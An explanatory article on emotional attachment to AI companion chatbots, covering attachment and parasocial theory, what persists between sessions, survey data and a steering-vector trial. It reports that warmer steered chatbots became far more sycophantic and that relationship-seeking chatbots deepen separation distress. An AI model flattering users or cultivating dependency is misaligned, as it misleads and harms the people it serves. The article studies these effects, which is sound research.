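# Designing AI memory and continuity to avoid harmful dependency

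## Attachment, parasocial bonds and what a chatbot carries from one session to the next

Some people who talk regularly with an AI chatbot form an emotional bond with it, and some of them come to depend on it in ways that harm them. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a character named Lily Rose on Replika, a companion app designed for ongoing emotional relationships with a chatbot. In early February 2023, the chatbot began rejecting the erotic role play that had become part of their routine, because the company had removed it. Butterworth called the character "a shell of her former self" (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Reuters).

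Butterworth had lost something even though the app still opened and the character still answered. Research on the bonds between infants and caregivers, and between audiences and performers, helps explain that loss. The rest of the explanation lies in the chatbot's engineering, which determines what persists between sessions and who can alter it.

### The attachment system

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby set out attachment theory most fully in a trilogy that began to appear in 1969. Human infants cannot protect themselves, and Bowlby argued that evolution had given them a system for keeping a protector close. He drew on control theory, and the system works much like a thermostat. Fear, illness or too much distance from the caregiver turns it on, and the infant cries, reaches or crawls until the caregiver is near. The caregiver's closeness turns the system off, and the infant goes back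 to playing.

An attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness to a particular figure for comfort and security, and suffers when that figure is lost. Because the bond is with that particular figure, a toddler who wants its mother will not settle for an equally kind stranger. Likewise, a user attached to one chatbot may not accept a better one.

Psychologists look for four markers of attachment. The person seeks closeness to the attachment figure and feels separation distress (sadness, anxiety or longing) when the figure is absent or gone. The person also turns to the figure for comfort when in trouble, treating it as a safe haven, and uses it as a secure base, gaining the confidence to go out and act independently from its support. This last marker is easy to overlook in a discussion of dependency because it makes people more independent, as when a child with a dependable caregiver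 roams further.

Some users describe chatbots as what attachment theory calls a secure base. In BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026), a Michigan jeweller who goes by Rae recalls going to a music festival alone except for "Barry", her ChatGPT companion: "He was in my pocket egging me on." Whether such bonds are attachments in Bowlby's full sense is an open question.

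The developmental psychologist Mary Ainsworth added the idea that attachments differ in quality. She watched infants in a procedure called the Strange Situation, in which a caregiver and infant play in an unfamiliar room, a stranger comes in, and the caregiver leaves and later returns. Securely attached infants explore while the caregiver is there, may cry when the caregiver leaves, and are glad when the caregiver returns. Anxious infants (also called ambivalent or resistant) show distress before the caregiver leaves, cling, and are hard to comfort at the reunion. Avoidant infants ignore the caregiver's departure and return, although heart-rate studies later suggested that they are distressed even when they look calm.

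The anxious style is usually explained by unpredictable care. If crying brings the caregiver only some of the time, the infant cannot learn when a signal will work, and falling silent risks missing a time when it would have worked. The safest course is to signal early, loudly and for a long while. If this explanation is right, a figure who responds inconsistently should produce more clinging than one who responds reliably. That prediction matters for products whose behaviour shifts from week to week. Tong reports that after the Replika update, Butterworth would see glimpses of the old Lily Rose, and then the replies would turn cold again. This is one man's experience, so it illustrates the prediction without testing it.

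Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver extended attachment theory to adult romance in the late 1980s. Adults do differ in attachment along similar lines to infants, but a person's style in infancy does not reliably last into adulthood. A meta-analysis found no significant stability between measurements more than 15 years apart. Critics also say the theory gives too much weight to mothers and too little to genes and culture. An adult's behaviour towards a chatbot is therefore not reliable evidence of their attachment in early childhood.

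This instability is partly encouraging, since steady experience with a responsive partner can make an adult more secure over time. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher who studies AI companions, makes a similar claim about chatbots. He told Boles (2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*) that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se", because it can bring a sense of security that makes people more resilient. But he warns that the user becomes vulnerable to whatever the company does next.

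The infant research also shows that the amount of attachment behaviour a child displays does not indicate how strong the bond is, and many secure children display rather little. The number of hours a user spends with a chatbot is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to how attached they are.

### A performer who answers back

Bowlby's caregiver is physically present and knows the child. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described a bond with someone who is not physically present and doesn't know the other person. A television presenter looks into the camera and talks as if to a friend, and viewers come to feel that they know the presenter, who doesn't know they exist. Horton and Wohl called this parasocial interaction. Later writers distinguish the experience during a programme from the parasocial bond, the lasting tie that a viewer carries from one programme to the next. Unlike in an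 ordinary acquaintance, only one side grows more familiar with the other over time.

Horton and Wohl thought that most people form parasocial bonds alongside a normal social life, and that a few use them to replace one. Perse and Rubin disputed this in 1989, finding that parasocial interaction grew naturally out of time spent with media figures. Applied to chatbots, Horton and Wohl's view suggests watching for users who lack company, while Perse and Rubin's suggests that anyone who spends enough time with a chatbot may grow attached.

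A chatbot also replies, and even crude replies can make people feel understood. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1966 program, used scripts and pattern matching to rephrase what users typed. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) reports that people said the program truly understood them, and that some asked for time alone with it.

The three authors, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, assess modern chatbots using a standard definition from research on human couples and friends. Two parties have a relationship if each influences the other, and a close one if that influence is strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting. Chatbots do well on frequency. Nineteen Replika users in one survey averaged two to three hours a day, and the average session with XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot, grew from five conversational turns in its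 first generation to 23 in its sixth. Chatbots only partly meet the diversity criterion, because a user can discuss cooking dinner with a chatbot but can't cook it with one.

The comparison breaks down over mutual influence. A user may change habits on a chatbot's advice, but the user's words change only what the chatbot says next, not the underlying language model. The chatbot also has no tangible needs, so the user never gets the benefit, well documented between humans, of making a sacrifice for a partner. On this account, a chatbot differs from a presenter because the conversation runs both ways, but it isn't a friend either, because only the user has anything at stake.

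Smith and colleagues also considered weak memory a limitation of chatbots. Replika users on Reddit complained of having to coach their companions on basic facts such as the user's name, and without a shared past a relationship cannot deepen as human ones do. The researchers expected better technology to remove this limit soon. This part of their analysis is the most likely to become outdated. It also raises the question of continuity, which never came up for television because a presenter's body and biography continue between broadcasts. A chatbot has neither, so the product has to reconstruct its character every time the user writes.

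### Four layers of an apparent individual

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation, and ordinary conversation does not change the model. Any resemblance between today's Lily Rose and tomorrow's must therefore come from four layers: the trained model, the instructions that set the persona, the current conversation and the stored memory.

The trained model is the deepest layer. Training sets a very large set of numbers, called weights, that shape the model's phrasing, its warmth and what it will refuse to do. Everyone who uses the same model shares the same weights. On a commercial service, the provider owns this layer, and users can only choose among the models on offer. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o, the model behind Rae's Barry, from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had withdrawn the model once before, during the release of GPT-5,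 but brought it back after some paying subscribers objected.

A chatbot's persona is the character it presents, including its name, tone, apparent feelings and way of treating the user. Much of it comes from written instructions that the product places before the conversation. The provider writes some of these, usually out of the user's sight, and many products let the user add more. General assistants can take on a persona as readily as companion apps can. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes "Theodore", a possessive and playful woodworker who is a customised version of Anthropic's assistant Claude. His partner Vera first used AI for tasks like counting the calories in her dogs' food, and says she never set out to create a companion.

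Most people do little to shape their chatbot's persona. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes. Of these, 28% had given the chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had set personality traits, while 55% had customised nothing. That majority talks to the provider's default persona, which can change even if their settings stay the same.

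Users shape the current conversation more directly than any other layer, because they write half of it. With each new message, the product sends the model the conversation so far, which is why a chatbot can keep up a joke or a mood over an evening. This layer by itself ends with the session, but a product can also have stored memory, which is information about the user that it keeps and gives to the model in later sessions. Users can often inspect or delete this information, but the provider decides what to store and how much of it reaches the model.

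| Layer | What it contributes | What the user can usually do | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | General manner, abilities, refusals | Choose among the models on offer | Retrain, replace or retire it |
| Persona instructions | Name, tone, relationship to the user | Write some of them, where the product allows | Write the rest; override or delete the user's |
| Current conversation | What the two have just said | Steer it, restart it, copy it | Cap its length; move it to another model |
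| Stored memory | Facts and history from earlier sessions | Often view or delete; sometimes export | Decide what to keep and what to feed back |

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users kept their conversations, but different models continued them. The company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations would default to newer models, and that custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users configure for themselves, would move across automatically. Rae tried the newer ChatGPT and found it "really rude". She then built her own platform, which lacked GPT-4o's processing power, and moved the memories there. She told BBC News that Barry was not quite the same there but was still with her, as if back from a long trip.

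Her two attempts suggest that shared history can preserve much of a companion's identity, and that the model's manner can spoil it, but these are the impressions of one person who badly wanted the second attempt to work. Other users have judged differently. On 15 July 2026, at least two large Chinese platforms shut down the human-like characters that users had built, when new national rules for such services took effect. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a feature whose title means "My AI lover disappeared this summer", follows some of those users. They had chosen their companions' personality, voice and manner of speaking, and the relationship between them, but they had no say in the deletion. Some exported chat logs of more than a million characters and loaded them into programs on their own machines. Others declined to try, believing that a companion with the same data and memories would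 still not be the same companion.

Users control all four layers only when they run the model on their own machine, and even then it is seldom the model they fell for. Otherwise, the user supplies most of what makes a companion personal, but the provider controls what makes it run, and the user sees only the replies. Butterworth thought code updates caused Lily Rose's cold spells, but he couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model, the instructions or a filter on top of both.

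### How many people this concerns

The most quoted recent figure is that 27% of Americans use AI chatbots for personal, emotional or social queries. Among those under 50, the share is almost 40%. The Washington Post reported both figures in September 2026, citing Elon University's *Elon research on Americans' use of AI companions*. The 27% figure comes from the survey by Rainie and Husser, for which the polling firm YouGov questioned internet-using adults in May 2026.

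*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the survey's main report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, defines companion users broadly, as anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Entertainment, one of the seven, was the most common, at 66% of the group. Only 20% had used AI for company when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of internet-using adults.

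Those smaller numbers fit well with a February survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center (2026). In Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 10% said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 use them for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reported from another Pew study that 12% of US teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

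Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend on how the question is worded. In an AP-NORC poll of July 2025, reported by Cheddar, just under two in ten adults said they had used AI for companionship, over four times Pew's later figure. A real fall of that size is hard to believe. The gap more likely comes from the wording, because "have used AI" includes people who tried any kind of AI once, while Pew asked what people use chatbots for.

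Dedicated companion apps account for little of the American total. Asked which chatbot they used most, 54% of the group in Rainie and Husser named ChatGPT and 27% Google's Gemini, against 1% for Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. The question covered all uses, so a person who works with ChatGPT and confides in Character.AI would count under ChatGPT. But only 8% had opened Character.AI in six months, and only 2% had used any chatbot not on the list, which omitted Replika. Most of these people confide in general assistants, whose makers also consider office work and web searches when they change a model.

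It is harder to say how many of them are attached. When asked directly, 31% of the group called their AI a friend. But when given three descriptions to choose from, only 17% picked "somewhat like a friend or confidante", and 45% said it was just a tool. The closest measure of separation distress was a question about how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reported that 36% would not miss it at all, 40% would miss it a bit and 24% a lot.

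## When attachment to an AI counts as harmful dependency

The 24% of users who said they would miss their AI a lot showed a sign of attachment, which may be harmless. Much of the research makes harm harder to judge because it doesn't separate frequent use, attachment, dependency and addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review of work on problematic AI use, cites a definition of generative AI addiction as excessive attachment to AI systems plus difficulty in stopping. This definition combines attachment with loss of control, although a person can have either without the other.

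How often someone uses an AI doesn't show whether they are attached to it. A programmer may spend all day with a chatbot and feel nothing for it, while someone who writes to an AI companion for ten minutes before bed may be attached. Dependency means relying on the AI for something, such as calming down after an argument. It becomes harmful when the person finds the reliance hard to control and it damages their wellbeing or displaces relationships, sleep or other activities.

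Calling an attachment to an AI an addiction is a clinical claim and needs the most evidence. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, notes that relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder, and reserves the term "problematic use" for people who lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite conflict and harm. According to *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion*, a systematic review of companion AI, the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on an AI as a clinical disorder.

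### The argument that companion users are attached

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that people who use companion apps show all four markers of attachment.

He cites interviews with 14 Replika users as evidence of closeness. They talked to the app every day, for minutes to hours, and some kept it open while they worked. In a separate study, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users who were asked a similar question rated the assistant below all their human relationships. This contrast limits the argument's scope, because most people who confide in an AI use a general assistant. The minority of ChatGPT users who treat it as a companion may still be attached to it, since an average over all users would hide their answers.

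His best evidence on separation distress comes from a survey that asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, and also losing a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing the companion as by the other losses, but to mourn it more than any of the other technologies. Only a beloved pet ranked higher. Disappointment is a normal response to a product that stops working, so the greater mourning suggests a stronger attachment to the companion, although users were predicting their grief and may have predicted it badly.

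The evidence for AI as a safe haven comes from experiments. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard accounted for much of the relief. Another study found that daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

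De Freitas calls the evidence for the secure base the most tentative of the four. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who received no app. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions. These findings suggest that the benefit can extend to the rest of life, but such studies rarely compare the chatbot with any other support. A sports club or a weekly phone call might have helped the students as much. Other studies suggest instead that companions replace human company or weaken social skills, though De Freitas notes that the two strongest of those had no comparison group without AI.

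Unfortunately, this weak marker is the one that matters most for judging harm. A person can show the other three while having less and less of a life outside the relationship.

De Freitas goes further and calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects, meaning they draw out especially strong attachment behaviour because they combine features that other attachment targets have only in part. His comparison covers seven features. In the version below, "yes" means he says the category has the feature fully or partially.

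| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appears to understand feelings | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Available on demand | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Appears to have an inner life | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affirms the person's feelings | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Unlikely to criticise or reject | | | Yes | | Yes |
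| Invites the person's care | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the AI column is full. The last row concerns chatbots that appear to need the user, which De Freitas treats as a separate route to engagement. Some entries are debatable. For instance, objects are not marked as non-judgemental, though a diary does not judge its owner.

A larger difficulty is that the number of features does not predict the strength of the bond, even in De Freitas's evidence. Pets have five of the seven features and AI companions have all seven, yet Replika users expected to mourn a pet more. Humans also have five, yet users felt closer to a family member than to the companion. Either some features matter much more than others, or something missing from the list, such as a body or a shared household, matters a lot. The comparison is more convincing as an explanation of why these bonds form so easily, since a companion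 app is almost the only thing that can give a lonely person an attentive, approving reply at three in the morning.

### What the critics say is missing

Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues were more sceptical in a critical narrative review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan reports that they examined 12 original studies, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints, and distinguished between physical robots, scripted chatbots and apps that run on large language models. They concluded that people do form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They also judged that involvement with social AI varies widely and that no single path leads from warm feelings to disorder.

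De Freitas does not claim that companion use is an addiction, so the two sides do not disagree about that. They also seem to agree on what attachment is, since the classic definition that Dolan gives has the same four functions. They disagree about whether existing studies demonstrate it. De Freitas draws his evidence for each marker from a different group of people: interviewees for closeness, survey respondents for mourning, experimental participants for comfort, and students for the secure base. If attachment is a single system operating within one person, evidence that some users show one marker and others show another does not establish that anyone has the whole system. De Freitas can fairly reply that studying the markers separately is a normal way to begin, and that researchers have long accepted looser bonds, with celebrities and even with objects, as forms of attachment.

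The twelve studies in the sceptical review fail to prove attachment, but they are not strong evidence against it. The records of the review's original database search were lost, so the team rebuilt the set of studies, dropping two sources and adding one they had overlooked. They describe the result as non-exhaustive. The review also covers work only up to 2025, and the mourning research that De Freitas relies on was not published in a journal until 2026.

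Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the same reactions. When Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, users wrote of grief, anger and loss. De Freitas treats such reactions as separation distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review of the clinical literature, likens them to withdrawal and suggests that chatbot use can produce patterns similar to behavioural addiction, even where no diagnosis would apply.

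These readings predict different responses to a rival app that still has the erotic features. If the users who left were in withdrawal, they miss an effect, and the app should satisfy most of them by supplying it. If they were in separation distress, they miss a particular individual, and the app should feel like a stranger. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* starts from a related observation, that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. It proposes testing whether difficulty adapting to a change in one particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. The editorial explicitly presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome.

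A study that could settle the dispute over attachment would follow the same users for months, measure all four markers in each of them, and compare the companion with other kinds of support as a secure base. For example, researchers could give regular users a stressful task, let them talk to their own companion, to an unfamiliar chatbot running on the same model, or to a friend, and record who goes on to attempt something difficult. If the familiar companion helped more than the unfamiliar one, De Freitas would have good evidence of a bond with a particular figure. If any friendly chatbot worked equally well, "companionship" would be the more accurate word. A claim of addiction would require evidence of users who repeatedly fail to control their use and whose work, health or relationships suffer for it, in a pattern that earlier depression or loneliness cannot explain.

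Until someone runs such studies, it seems reasonable to speak of attachment in the heaviest users of companion apps, where the evidence of closeness and mourning is fairly strong, and to leave the question open for typical users of general assistants. We can assess harm without settling that question, because a person who is attached to an AI may be thriving, while others may be unable to stop using one even though they aren't attached to it.

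### Wanting more while enjoying less

Addiction research offers a warning sign that applies whichever side is right. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that pleasure and the drive to obtain it depend on different brain processes, a theory they restate in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). In their account, the mesolimbic dopamine system produces the drive to pursue a reward ("wanting") but not the pleasure of having it ("liking"). Drugs can make this system oversensitive for a long time in vulnerable people, who then want the drug more and more while liking it no better than before.

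*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that "wanting" in this sense need not involve a conscious goal or feel pleasant. Someone can sincerely intend to stop and still feel the pull. In gambling, which involves no drug, the article links wanting to the anticipation of a win and liking to the response to the result. For a chatbot user, the equivalents are the urge to open the app when the phone lights up and how the conversation then feels. Robinson and Berridge discuss behavioural addictions only as a potential extension of their theory, so for chatbots the brain mechanism remains an analogy. Asking people how much they enjoyed the last conversation and how strongly they feel drawn to the next can still reveal the behavioural pattern.

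Enjoyment of an activity and the pull to return to it usually rise and fall together. People who tire of a television series, for example, stop watching it. When enjoyment falls but the pull grows, the person is returning for some reason other than the pleasure that first drew them in, and that deserves attention even if the total time is modest.

Hours of use are much less informative. They can rise because someone has broken a leg, started a large project or become absorbed in writing a long story with a chatbot. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a study of companion users, warns that reports of over-reliance do not justify treating intensive use as disordered in itself. Counting hours can also miss people in trouble, such as a man who spends 40 minutes every night in a conversation he no longer enjoys but feels unable to skip. This matters particularly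 to providers because their logs record how often people come back, but not whether they were glad they did. If people came to want a product more while liking it less, its daily use figures would still make it look successful.

Wanting to use an AI without enjoying it can also be a misleading sign of harmful dependency. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found early evidence of this pattern in a month-long trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. But they point out that excitement also fades in healthy long-term human relationships while attachment deepens. Those relationships are different because they continue to benefit people. Similarly, people are right to continue physiotherapy even when they don't enjoy it. Wanting without liking is therefore a reason to look more closely at someone's use, but judging whether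 that use is harmful requires separate criteria.

### Four criteria

The first criterion for harmful dependency is loss of control, which a user shows if they repeatedly try to cut down and fail, or regularly stay far longer than they meant to. Choosing to spend a whole evening with a chatbot is not a loss of control, even if others find it odd.

Displacement refers to the activities that AI use replaces. It should be judged against what this person would otherwise be doing, which may be very different from an ideal life full of friends. An hour taken from sleep or a child's bedtime counts toward harmful dependency, but an hour taken from late-night television probably does not.

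Sadness is normal when people lose something they love, so distress is easy to misread as a sign of harm. It counts as evidence of harm when it lasts or keeps interfering with daily life. The editorial on irreplaceable AI similarly argues that a meaningful bond can support a person's life, and that concern begins when adapting it "repeatedly becomes difficult and consequential".

The remaining criterion is benefit, meaning whether the chatbot improves the person's life away from the screen. Relief during the conversation is a benefit, but a small one if the person feels worse an hour later.

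Under the definition used here, attachment to an AI counts as harmful dependency when a person has lost control of their use and that use causes displacement or lasting damage to their wellbeing. It still counts if they also benefit, since a person can get real comfort from something that is ruining their sleep. The benefits do matter in deciding how to respond, because taking a chatbot away from someone who draws support from it may leave them worse off than helping them use it less.

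This definition has an awkward gap, because it excludes someone who calmly decides that people are too much trouble and drops all of them for a companion app. That person has not lost control. They may well come to harm, but through a choice they could still reverse, and calling it dependency would stretch the word to cover any way of living that an observer dislikes.

### Three cases

Suppose a woman in her late seventies who can no longer manage the stairs talks to a chatbot every day. It encouraged her to ring members of her old choir, and two of them now visit each week. She could skip a day without much trouble, the chats have replaced only some daytime television, and she sees more people than before. She may be attached to the chatbot, and she would be sad if the service closed, but this is not harmful dependency. If anything, the chatbot is a secure base from which she has renewed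 other relationships.

Some survey evidence suggests that cases like hers are realistic. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. After adjustment for health, household and other circumstances, those users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users on a three-question loneliness scale. The difference was 1.6 points among people with few human contacts and 0.7 among people with many. But among users, each extra point on a measure of emotional dependence was associated with scoring about 0.75 points higher on the loneliness scale, even after adjustment for how often they used the AI.

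That illustrates well why frequency of use and dependence need to be measured separately, but it cannot show what caused what. The survey took place at one point in time, with a non-random sample, and lonelier people may simply be more likely to become dependent. However, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers, which found that chatbot use itself and loneliness tend to go together, with effects in both directions. The judgment about the housebound woman depends on the choir's visits, and it would change if she began turning the visitors away to talk to the chatbot.

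A man who spends eight hours a day in role play with an AI companion and hides it from his wife may be harmfully dependent, but these facts don't settle it. Eight hours is half his waking day, so the role play has almost certainly displaced something, and the secrecy suggests that his wife is losing out. But people hide harmless things that they expect others to mock, and he might be able to quit tomorrow. We would also need to know whether he has tried to stop.

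PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes a study of Reddit discussions in which people recounted their own compulsive chatbot use. Many had found that willpower alone was not enough, and deleting the app gave mixed results. Among those who used chatbots for sexual scenarios, privacy protected them from judgement and so reinforced the habit. Secrecy may therefore contribute to the loss of control as well as result from it. These discussions attract people who already believe they have a problem, so they are weak evidence of how common this is. If the man has deleted and reinstalled the app three times, his case meets the definition. The study also suggests a possible remedy, since people hooked on escapist role play did well when they replaced it with fan fiction or drawing, which offered a similar kind of story.

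The last case is an accountant who uses an assistant for most of her work and becomes anxious when it goes down. Her answers to many questionnaires would make her look dependent. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some measures of "AI dependence" adapt the symptoms of behavioural addiction, such as craving and withdrawal, and so risk confounding emotional with functional dependence. But her anxiety is about a filing deadline, and an equally good replacement would end it within minutes. Lily Rose's partner could not be replaced that way.

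*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, classifies functional reliance on AI for tasks or decisions separately from attachment. Deference to the AI's expertise also has its own category. Praise for the AI's intellect counts as attachment only if the user's self-worth becomes tied to the AI's approval or the user expresses an emotional need for the AI beyond the work. By the four criteria, the accountant is fine as long as she can close the laptop at six. Her skills may decline from lack of practice, but that is a separate problem from harmful dependency.

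Her situation could still change without any decision on her part, as it did for Vera, the partner of the Claude character Theodore.

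## What weeks and months of use do to users

Vera's history can't show how often practical use turns into a romance, or how much the chatbot contributed to hers. People who talk to a chatbot every evening may have been lonelier to begin with than people who don't. If so, surveys would link chatbot use to loneliness whatever effect the chatbot has. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. Several teams have now run such trials for weeks at a time.

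The most informative study is a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. They varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, meaning how strongly it invited a personal bond, for example by claiming to have feelings, telling a life story or saying it cared about the user.

### Setting the strength with a steering vector

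The simplest way to make a chatbot warmer is to give it a written instruction, but users can override it with their own requests. Kirk and colleagues simulated conversations in which the user, halfway through, told the chatbot to act more like a tool or more like a close friend. Chatbots given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. If participants in a trial made such requests, the warm and cold groups could end up talking to much the same chatbot.

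A steering vector avoids this by acting inside the model. As a language model processes a conversation, it turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer before it produces the next word. A steering vector is a list of the same length that pushes the model towards a particular trait when added to the activations. At layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model made by Meta, the researchers replaced each list of activations *h* with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and λ is a number they could choose.

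To find *v*, they assembled about 16,000 examples, each with a warm and a cold reply to the same message. An algorithm adjusted *v* until adding it made the model more likely to produce the warm reply and less likely to produce the cold one, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's weights did not change.

The multiplier λ adjusts the chatbot's manner. At +1 the chatbot jokes, claims to have emotions and experiences, and confides in the user. At 0 it is ordinary Llama, and at −1 it is formal and distant. In the simulated conversations, requests for a different manner shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

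A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and that its replies stayed coherent. But raising λ also increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The main trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Participants with a warm chatbot therefore probably had a more agreeable one too, and the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth and agreeableness.

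### A month of weekday conversations

Between April and June 2025, 2,028 UK adults, representative of the census in age, gender and race, signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths, from −1 to +1, and separately to either discussing emotional and personal matters or debating UK policy. They also randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but memory made little difference to most outcomes. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end, and dropout rates were similar across groups.

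Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. They came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Comparisons between a single session and a month of use are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons between groups within the month-long study.

The table shows the average gap between people with a relationship-seeking chatbot (λ above zero) and people with a relationship-avoiding one (λ below zero). All scales run from 0 to 100.

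| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Found it likeable | +5.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when the week's conversations ended (separation distress) | +6.0 |
| Relied on it or wished to between sessions | +2.7 |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
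| Saw it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one, but by the twentieth the gap was down to four. The relationship-seeking chatbot's ratings fell, and the other's rose by about as much. Helpfulness ratings showed no such shift. Developers usually tune models on people's reactions to single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that those reactions overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot a month later.

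Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about two points a week, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. A growing bond would produce that rise, but the end of any pleasant routine might too, and people with the coldest chatbots also grew sadder. The increase was steeper with relationship-seeking chatbots, though only just statistically significant. Over the same weeks, people in every group felt less understood by the chatbot, and the decline was faster with the warmer ones. If a friendship were deepening, one would expect people to feel more understood as their separation distress grew.

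Attachment, appeal and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, about λ = 0.5, and people liked the chatbot less at full strength. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A company that tones down an effusive chatbot could therefore make users more attached to it. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and placed the median 2025 model at about λ = 0.28, slightly closer to the attachment peak than to ordinary Llama.

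Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers ended the trial by testing whether participants would spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. They told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately for the same pay. About 44% said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 36 among those who left immediately.

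Some of these goodbyes may have been good manners, since people are often polite to machines. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which suggests that something more than politeness had developed, although people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. The 44% also doesn't measure the effect of warmth. Overall, people with relationship-seeking chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones, because the coldest chatbot drew many goodbyes too. About 16% of people felt worse about the coldest chatbot after saying goodbye, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other strengths.

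### Who wanted more while liking less

Those averages could hide large differences between individuals, so the researchers drew two trend lines for each participant. One tracked liking, using the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and the other tracked wanting, using the weekly question about sadness. Both lines rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern that addiction researchers treat as a warning sign.

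Kirk and colleagues measured how much the chatbot's manner contributed using the number needed to harm, an epidemiological measure equal to one divided by the difference in risk between exposed and unexposed people. The result was 23, meaning that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed the pattern. The number fell to 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot to people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

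A number needed to harm of 23 is a difference of just over four percentage points. The reported odds ratio implies that roughly 21% of people with a cold chatbot showed the pattern, against 25% with a warm one. For warmth combined with emotional conversations, the figures would be about 18% and 27%. Much of the pattern therefore appeared regardless of the chatbot's manner. The classification also depends only on whether each trend line went up or down, so someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 while their liking fell by a point counts the same as someone who became miserable. "Harm" here means this pattern of trends, not loss of control or lost sleep, which the trial's main outcomes did not cover.

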